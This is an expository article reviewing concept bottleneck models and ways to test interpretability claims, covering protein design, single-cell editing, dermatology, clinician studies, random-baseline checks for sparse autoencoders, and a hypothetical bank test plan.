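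## Do concept models work with specialist vocabularies in medicine and biology?

Dermatology and protein chemistry already have standard terms, such as "plaque" and "net charge", that textbooks define, so specialists don't need a language model to invent concepts. But only specialists can label much of the data, and their time is expensive and they often disagree. Mistakes also matter more, since a doctor who believes a wrong explanation might fail to remove a melanoma.

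### Measured properties and judged ones

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Anyone with the string can calculate many of the protein's properties. One is GRAVY, the average of a score for how strongly each amino acid repels water. Isoleucine scores 4.5 and glutamate −3.5, so replacing one isoleucine with glutamate in a chain of 100 lowers GRAVY by 8 / 100 = 0.08. Labeling a protein with its GRAVY value takes almost no computation, and anyone can check the result.

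There is no such formula for deciding whether the pigment lines in a mole are "thick". Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, measured how much clinicians' judgments vary. Clinicians looked at magnified photographs of melanomas and harmless moles and chose criteria from a list to explain each diagnosis. The researchers then compared every two clinicians who had seen the same image, using the Dice coefficient:

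2 × (criteria both chose) / (criteria one chose + criteria the other chose)

If one clinician picks two criteria, the other picks three, and they share one, the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. The average over 5,165 pairs was 0.28. Some pairs presumably disagreed about the diagnosis too, which would lower the overlap because melanomas and moles have separate criteria. Even so, when a model's explanation differs from one clinician's, it's often unclear which is wrong.

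### Proteins: 718 concepts, 14 of them easy to check

The models in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* fill in hidden amino acids. Their last layer is linear and takes scores for named concepts and an unnamed part. Of the 718 concepts, 704 are database annotations, such as a protein's function or the organism it comes from. Software calculates the other 14 from the sequence.

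The table compares the models with two families that have no concept layer. It gives perplexity on 10,000 antibodies, and lower is better.

| Model | 24 million parameters | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With concepts | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| LBSTER | 8.20 | 2.97 | not given | not given |
| ESM2 | not given | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |

The concept models do better in four of the five comparisons, so the bottleneck doesn't obviously hurt performance here. But the models also differ in their training. LBSTER is probably the fairest comparison because the researchers adapted its training setup, and it does better than the concept model in one of their two comparisons. The results also cover only antibodies, which are one family of proteins.

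To test whether the concepts could control the model's output, the researchers hid 5% of a protein's amino acids, set one concept to its highest or lowest value, and had the model fill in the hidden amino acids. They then recalculated the corresponding property from the new sequence. The property moved in the intended direction almost every time, compared with about half the time by chance. When they changed charge and GRAVY together, both moved in the intended direction in 94% of cases.

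Checking a property with a formula is better than asking a language model whether a text expresses a concept, because the formula is independent of the model. However, most of the 14 properties depend mainly on the chain's amino acid content, and the last layer turns concept scores directly into preferences for certain amino acids. To raise "aromaticity", for example, the model only has to insert more of three amino acids. The other 704 concepts have no such formula, so the near-perfect result covers 2% of the vocabulary. Larger models had lower perplexity but did not control concepts any better.

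Chemists can also inspect the weights. The smallest model's weights link acidic amino acids to lower charge and basic ones to higher charge. They also reflect histidine's greater positive charge at pH 6 than at pH 7. The researchers then deliberately spoiled another model's training by changing how it scaled aromaticity. Raising the value of that concept had no effect, and its weights were close to zero, so an expert could have spotted the fault from the weights alone.

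In a final test, the model made at most five changes to siltuximab, an approved antibody drug with a large water-repelling patch. It lowered GRAVY more than every alternative except LaMBO-2, a model trained specifically for that property. These results all come from software, so we can't tell from them whether the redesigned drug would work.

### Single cells: predicting a treatment that never happened

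*Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents scCBGM, a model built to estimate what an untreated cell would have looked like after receiving a drug. The model splits information about the activity of a cell's genes into named concepts and an unnamed part. A user changes a concept such as "treated", and the model reconstructs the gene activity.

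The vocabularies are small and come mostly from the experiments. One dataset of immune cells has eight concepts, seven for broad cell types and one for whether the cell received interferon-beta, an immune signal. Another dataset covers 86 immune signals, and a third covers doses of the toxin TCDD in liver cells.

Nobody can measure the same cell both with and without a treatment, so the researchers compare populations. They leave one treated cell type out of training, edit untreated cells of that type, and measure the distance from the edited cells to the real treated cells. They divide this by the distance from the real treated cells to the most similar population in the training data. A ratio below 1 means the edited cells are closer to the real treated cells than that population is.

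The strongest version of scCBGM uses flow matching, which generates data by gradually transforming random noise. The researchers compared it with a flow-matching model that had the same labels but no bottleneck. The concept model had a lower (better) ratio for 10 of 14 cell groups, roughly the same ratio for two and a clearly worse one for two. Its ratio was 0.156 against 0.487 for one group of T cells, but 1.171 against 0.394 for one group of monocytes.

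On the data with 86 immune signals, a model without a concept layer did about as well as scCBGM. It combined flow matching with a conditional autoencoder, which compresses each cell's data and uses the labels to reconstruct it. So good predictions don't always depend on the concept layer.

Some concepts in biology also depend on judgement, such as the activity of a signalling pathway, which has to be estimated, unlike a dose, which is known from the experiment. Andersson and colleagues used simulated cells, for which they knew the correct answer, to test the effect of bad labels. Wrong, irrelevant, missing and duplicated labels did little harm to scCBGM's performance, and it outperformed an earlier concept bottleneck generative model in every condition.

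The researchers also used the model to suggest why some liver cells barely respond to TCDD. When they increased the activity of certain pathways in the model along with the toxin, the edited cells resembled cells that had responded strongly. A laboratory would still have to test that idea. The model can combine treatments included among its concepts in new ways, but it can't predict the effects of other treatments.

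### Skin disease: a medical vocabulary can still be incomplete

Huang, Li and Lin (2026), in *DermKG*, asked how well anyone could diagnose skin disease from correct concept labels alone. They used 3,230 photographs of 113 diseases, which dermatologists had labelled with 48 concepts.

Two lesions with identical labels must get the same diagnosis, so the best strategy is to name the most common disease for each combination of labels. If ten lesions share the same labels and the most common disease among them is psoriasis, with four cases, at most four of the ten diagnoses can be right. The 3,230 lesions had only 813 different combinations, and one of these, "plaque" plus "erythema" (a raised patch with redness), accounted for 11.1% of the images.

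Accuracy on these images therefore can't exceed 38.9%, even with perfect concept detection. The limit is 77.6% for nine broad disease categories, but always guessing the largest category gets 65.1%.

The 38.9% is inflated because a description that occurs only once always counts as a correct diagnosis. On held-out images, the best model tested named the right disease only 19.0% of the time. But the 38.9% may also understate how well the vocabulary can distinguish diseases, because some of the 113 disease labels overlap (superficial spreading melanoma is a type of melanoma) and the dermatologists marked only about three concepts per image. More thorough labelling might separate more diseases.

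Still, this is a large gap for a vocabulary that specialists use every day. In a clinic, specialists would also know the patient's history. An image model that beat 38.9% on this dataset would have to use information beyond these yes-or-no concepts, as CBMs seem to do on the bird photographs.

Labels are the other bottleneck, and MONET, a 2024 model, was an early attempt to produce them automatically. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* describes it as a CLIP-like model trained on 105,550 pairs of skin images and text from medical papers and textbooks. Hugging Face's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)* calls its labels competitive with those of models trained on dermatologists' annotations.

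Later work supports training on medical images. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, one model scores the concepts and a language model turns them into a diagnosis. With general models such as CLIP doing the scoring, the system mostly called lesions benign. MONET and a newer dermatology model, ExpLICD, did best. Systems using ExpLICD beat a traditional CBM by 1.5% to 8% in balanced accuracy on three datasets. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each diagnosis, so a model can't do well by always choosing the common one.)

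Checking machine-made names remains difficult. *DDxBasis* (2026) used MONET to name patterns inside another model and compared the names with structures that dermatologists had marked on 2,590 lesions. The markings cover only five structures, so they can't confirm a name for anything else.

Expert labels take less extra work to obtain in radiology, because radiologists already write reports. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes a system that uses phrases chosen by radiologists to find concepts in these reports. This keeps the vocabulary clinical, but a report may leave out a finding that was irrelevant to the doctor's question, so a missing label is as ambiguous as in Atlas.

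### Do concept explanations help clinicians?

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues used 18 criteria in their melanoma study, ten for melanomas and eight for moles. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images. The model predicted which criteria were present and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma criteria. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network, and each figure had a margin of error of more than five points.

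The researchers describe the model's explanations as strongly aligned with clinicians'. The average overlap was 0.27, about the same as between two clinicians. That is reassuring, but it is a low standard because the clinicians' own explanations overlapped so little.

They then tested whether the explanations helped clinicians, who diagnosed first from the images alone, then with the model's prediction, and then with its prediction and explanation. The table also includes two later studies. The first two rows give balanced accuracy, and the last gives the average error in estimating a fetus's age from an ultrasound scan.

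| Study | Clinicians | Alone | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* | 10 | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

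In the 2024 study, the model's predictions improved clinicians' accuracy, but adding explanations produced no significant further improvement. The explanations did raise clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. When the model was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63.0% without. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the concepts helped clinicians catch errors, so it isn't clear that the added trust is a benefit.

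The 2025 study found a significant improvement of 2.8 percentage points in dermatologists' accuracy. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so the average gain was less than half an image per person. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

Everyone also saw the images first with plain predictions and then with explanations. The researchers argue that doctors rarely remember such images, but no comparison group saw the plain predictions twice, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the images again or getting used to the system.

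A more basic problem with treating this as a success for concept bottlenecks is that the 2025 model's diagnosis no longer had to follow from the concepts. To improve accuracy, the researchers gave the model a separate output for the diagnosis and trained it partly on images without concept labels. It scored 86.5% on the main test set, against 83.6% for an ordinary network, and the two performed equally well on images from another clinic. The study shows that relevant explanations may help dermatologists, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer.

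The model in the ultrasound study explained its predictions by comparing parts of a scan with parts of scans from its training data, without naming concepts. Nicolson and colleagues found that seeing the model's predictions substantially reduced clinicians' errors. Adding the explanations had no significant further effect and made some clinicians less accurate. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. The model's own predictions were off by 9.4 days, so clinicians would have done better on average by copying them.

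Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several studies, explanations based on concepts or examples were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Highlighting parts of an image mostly improved clinicians' opinions rather than their decisions. But the reviewers call this research "methodologically fragile" and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

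### From expert terms to ordinary language

Specialist vocabularies work best when a concept can be checked against something outside the model, such as a formula or a record of the dose. Most of the concepts in Atlas cannot be checked this way. Sarcasm, for example, has no formula, and no single profession could judge every topic in the training text.

Generated proteins are also easier to control than generated prose. The protein models choose from 33 tokens, and adding an acidic amino acid lowers the charge of almost any protein. A word's effect depends more on context, so "great" can make one review more positive and another more sarcastic.

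## How can a claim that a model is interpretable be tested?

A formula can settle whether a redesigned protein has a lower charge. Nothing comparable can settle whether a language model is interpretable, partly because the word covers several claims that need different evidence. Suppose a developer says that a model has a "contract law" concept. That could mean any of four things:

- Someone can tell from the model's activations whether a text is about contract law, so the concept is decodable.
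- The model uses this information to produce its answer.
- "Contract law" is the right name for what the variable responds to, and "formal documents" would be wrong.
- The explanation helps someone do something, such as catch a mistake.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, AxBench's linear probes detected concepts well but steered badly. Madsen and colleagues' five conditions for inherent interpretability cover use and naming, but a model could meet all five without helping anyone.

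Each claim has a usual test, and each test has a way of going wrong.

| Claim | Usual test | What can pass by mistake | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Predict the concept from the activations | One feature out of thousands that matches the concept by luck | The same search through random features |
| Used | Edit the concept and watch the output | An edit that puts the model in a state it never normally enters | Activations taken from real inputs |
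| Name is right | Use the name to guess which texts activate the variable | A vague name, tested against unrelated texts | Texts and names that nearly fit |
| Helps someone | Compare decisions with and without the explanation | A benefit that comes from seeing the prediction | A group that sees only the prediction |

### What does a random baseline score?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. It argues that AI research has the same problem as a neuroscience study in which a dead salmon was shown pictures of people in social situations while in an MRI scanner. Standard analyses of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. Similarly, the paper argues, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses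 can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. An automatic pipeline rated the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained models. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports similar ratings in many settings across a wide range of model sizes.

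A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond only to "Colorado" even though the network has learned nothing. The feature's name then correctly describes the text but doesn't show what the model learned. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other researchers replied that they accept the result but think the naming pipeline partly explains it.

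Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model and randomised the SAE instead, either its encoder, which scores the features, or its decoder, which holds their directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns.
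- The frozen encoder has random rules for what activates each feature. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Each version went through several tests. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well that feature classifies new texts, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The aim is for the model to place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

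| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on both probing and editing. One baseline scores 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and a different baseline scores 0.73 on editing, against 0.72.

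The frozen decoder is also an odd control for probing, because probing uses only the encoder, which is still trained normally when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is a fairer control. It scores 0.14 above chance, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE, so random features achieve more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

On causal editing, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact and would always preserve the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore little better than making no edit. Only the soft-frozen version scores about as well as the trained SAE, and its directions aren't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any useful direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional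 space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, so even a small amount of learning improves editing considerably.

Trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models, several layers and different SAE designs. Because each version had only three training runs, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

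The automatic naming result is harder to explain away. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used the description to tell 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 random ones that didn't. The second model was right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. As with Goodfire's neurons, though, the test was easy because the comparison texts were random.

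Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was solvable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others 7–9%, mostly the common ones. An auditor using an SAE to look for a rare but dangerous concept could therefore miss it.

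They describe this as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs". The same kind of control works for concept bottlenecks, where Schmalwasser et al. and others found that models using random concepts can be nearly as accurate as those using real ones. A developer should report how much a score improves on the best random baseline, because the raw score includes what that baseline would also achieve.

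### Several explanations can fit the same network

Beating a random baseline doesn't mean that an explanation is the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including:

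(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same answer, but they describe different steps for computing it. If both inputs are 1, both parts of the first formula, "A or B" and "A and B", are 1, while both parts of the second are 0.

The researchers tested every sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The researchers also took two candidate formulas and searched the network for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps, including when they changed those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

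Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 under the first method and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, presumably because this left less spare capacity.

Many of these explanations must overlap heavily, and nobody can run the same search on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not extend to such models, but they ask anyone who believes that to show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

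A concept layer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Training fixes in advance which variable stands for which concept, but the weights on "hooked beak" in the earlier example could still be positive, negative or zero without changing any prediction, and everything before the concept layer can still be explained in competing ways.

Several explanations can fit the same model, and how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a developer only wants to steer the model, any explanation that predicts the effect of an edit will do. But if a bank has to tell a customer why it refused a loan, giving one of several explanations that fit is not enough.

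### An edit can work even if the model ignores the concept

Editing a model usually gives better evidence than probing it, but an edit can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about this problem. Defenders of one editing method replied that its explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour. That is true, but it doesn't mean the model normally works that way.

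This can happen in a made-up model with two internal numbers, a and b. On ordinary inputs, a is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, while b is always 0. The output is 5 × b, so it is always 0 and the concept has no effect on it.

Suppose a researcher studies the direction halfway between a and b. A probe along this direction detects the concept perfectly, because a changes with the concept. The researcher then takes an input without the concept, (0, 0), and moves it along this direction until the probe's reading matches its reading when the concept is present. The new state is (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises from 0 to 2.5. The direction passes both a decoding test and an editing test even though the model never uses the concept.

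The warning sign is that b is never 0.5 on a real input. If the researcher had copied the whole state, (1, 0), from an input that contains the concept, the output would have stayed at 0.

### Robots and Sudoku: tests with known answers

Real datasets rarely come with a complete list of the right concepts, so when a concept model fails, it is hard to tell whether the model or the data caused the failure. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using artificial tasks whose rules the researchers set.

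In one task, a model classifies pictures of robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". The type depends on body parts such as the shape of the feet, which come in ten varieties, but the training images show only six of them. An ordinary network without concepts gets 88% right. The table gives the accuracy of CBMs with different vocabularies, before and after corrections by a simulated expert that is right about each concept 80% of the time.

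| Concepts | No corrections | Expert corrects up to one | Expert corrects all | Perfect correction of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ones the rule uses | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Ones people would list from the training images | 77.6% | 81.8% | 80.5% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 57.6% | 52.3% | 53.6% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 61.9% | 55.4% | 64.1% |

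The concept bottleneck model (CBM) clearly outperforms the ordinary network only when it has exactly the right concepts and the person correcting its concept scores never makes mistakes. With a fallible expert, the CBM does about as well as the ordinary network after one correction, then gets worse as the expert overrules scores that were already right.

With the list drawn from the training images, the CBM is about two points behind the ordinary network even after perfect correction. The gap comes from robots with one of the four unfamiliar foot types. All the listed foot concepts are false for these robots, and the fully corrected model classifies 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Three more flexible designs, which can use extra information that bypasses the concepts, didn't beat the ordinary network with this list either.

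In the last two rows, replacing the model's concept scores with the correct answers lowers its accuracy. To find out why, the researchers replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, without correcting any mistakes. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models must have relied on extra information in the exact scores, a problem known as leakage. This test for leakage needs no human labels.

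Average concept accuracy poorly predicted whether corrections helped. A language model corrected concepts about as accurately as the simulated expert, at around 80%, but its corrections achieved only 11% of the possible improvement, compared with 42% for the expert's. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether the robot had knees, the concept on which the CBM most needed correction.

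The other task is to check whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. The 27 concepts are the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks, and the grid is valid only if all 27 are correct. A model may pass uncertain grids to a person, but it has to be 99% accurate on those it keeps. The benchmark then calculates

work saved = share of grids the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks

The CBM saved 80% of the work without help and 82% when a person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain grid. An ordinary network saved less than 3%. The comparison is a bit uneven, because there were only 1,000 grids and the CBM also got 27 concept labels for each one. But it shows that concepts ought to help on tasks where the answer follows from a complete list of things a person can check. The researchers expect similar results for checking whether official forms are complete.

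Even here, longer concept lists are more likely to contain an error. If each of a grid's 27 concepts is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of grids have at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁷). At a 3% error rate, 56% do. Blurring the benchmark's images produced a similar rise, and the CBM's unaided savings fell to 59%.

These tests use programs in place of human experts, so they can't measure whether people would notice a wrong concept or bother to correct it.

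### How good is the evidence for Atlas's names?

For Atlas, Guide Labs did ask people in the study described earlier. The study used 100 concepts, with ten from each of the nine largest branches of a library classification and ten from the remaining branches.

The annotators, who had to name each concept from a list of words alone, gave 303 responses. On average, they rated the concepts 3.52 out of 5 for how recognisable they were. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and another 27% were borderline. They were unanimous on only 53% of concepts when judging whether the words were coherent. Science makes up 38% of Atlas but was just one of the ten groups, so these percentages don't describe the vocabulary as a whole.

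In the second stage, which compared different names for the same words, the raters didn't know where the names came from and never rated their own.

| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| From Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| From another annotator | 3.50 | 402 |
| Of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 205 |
| Of a neighbour in the classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

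Madsen and colleagues estimate a 62% chance that an Atlas name outscores a human one, with a 95% interval of 58% to 66%. The advantage was about half a point when the word lists were reasonably clear but only 0.22 points when they were confusing. This is some evidence that the Atlas names describe real patterns, since a model that just produced nice-sounding phrases should do equally well on confusing lists.

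The comparison with human-written names was not quite fair, because the people who wrote them saw only a list of words, while Mistral was given 50 to 100 tags for each concept before naming it. The wrong names are a better control. The raters had to reject names of related concepts, and did so, whereas many automatic tests use random text for comparison.

The second stage covered only 34 of the 33,732 concepts. Even if those 34 were a random sample and every name was right, we could say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 8% of the names in Atlas, or roughly 2,800, are wrong. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study tests their naming method rather than each concept, and that some domains need further audits.

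### How many concepts can a person use?

Even perfectly named concepts are no use if there are too many to read. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* puts the upper limit at 32 concepts, based on human studies. Steerling-8B uses 160 concepts per token, counting both named and unnamed ones, which is five times that limit. The named concepts alone reach the limit.

The limit for careful checking is probably lower. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, people saw only six concepts and still left at least two thirds of the wrong ones uncorrected.

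Guide Labs shortens its explanations by adding up each concept's contributions over a passage and showing the largest totals. This makes them easier to read but can hide concepts whose contributions cancel out. If a concept adds 2 to the logit at ten tokens and subtracts 2 at ten others, its total is zero and it drops off the list, although it may have changed all twenty tokens. A test of such an explanation should therefore evaluate the short list that users will see, because that list can omit important concepts even when the full calculation is accurate.

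### A test plan for one imagined model

A hypothetical bank uses a language model to read customers' complaints and send the urgent ones to a specialist. The model has 2,000 named concepts and shows staff the five that contributed most to each decision. The developer says this lets staff see why the model marked a complaint as urgent and catch mistakes.

Before running anything, the testers write down what they will measure and what result would count as failure. They pick 100 concepts at random and another 100 from those that most affect the model's decisions.

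1. **Can the model detect the concepts?** People label 200 letters for each concept, including many near misses. For "threat of legal action", these would be letters that mention a solicitor without threatening anything. That makes 40,000 labels, or about 56 hours of work at five seconds each. The testers compare the model's scores with a keyword search, with random directions in the same model and with an untrained copy of the network.

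2. **Does it use them?** Take a letter with a logit of 1.2, where anything above 0 counts as urgent. The explanation says that the legal threat contributed 1.8. The testers therefore predict that without the threat, the logit will fall to −0.6 and the letter will no longer be urgent. They record this prediction and only then edit the concept inside the model, letting any residual recalculate itself. They also delete the threat from the letter and run the model again, which avoids dormant pathways. If the logit only falls to 0.9, most of the threat's supposed effect must come from something else. They repeat this for 100 letters, and as a control they also delete an unrelated sentence of similar length from each one. Finally, they replace all the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers to check for leakage.

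3. **Are the names right?** People who haven't seen the names read passages that activate each concept strongly, moderately and weakly, and write their own. Other people then rate those names blind, mixed in with the model's name and the names of similar concepts. Even if all 100 randomly chosen names pass, up to about 3% of the vocabulary, or 60 concepts, could still have bad names.

4. **Do the explanations help?** The bank randomly assigns staff to three groups. One sees only the model's decision, one also sees the five concepts, and one sees five concepts taken from a different letter with the same decision. The third group is a placebo, in case any official-looking explanation makes people more careful or more trusting. The testers count how many of the model's mistakes each group catches and how many correct decisions it overturns.

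The last part needs the most people. In Bogani and colleagues' email study, showing people concepts raised their accuracy on the model's mistakes from 55% to 68%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% significance level, each group would have to judge about 220 of the model's mistakes. If every employee reads ten letters and the model is wrong about two of them, each group needs at least 110 employees.

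The results could well be mixed. Suppose the model detects legal threats and the concept is named correctly, but deleting the threats rarely changes the model's decisions. The bank could still use the concept to search its letters, but it shouldn't tell a customer that the threat was the reason for the decision.
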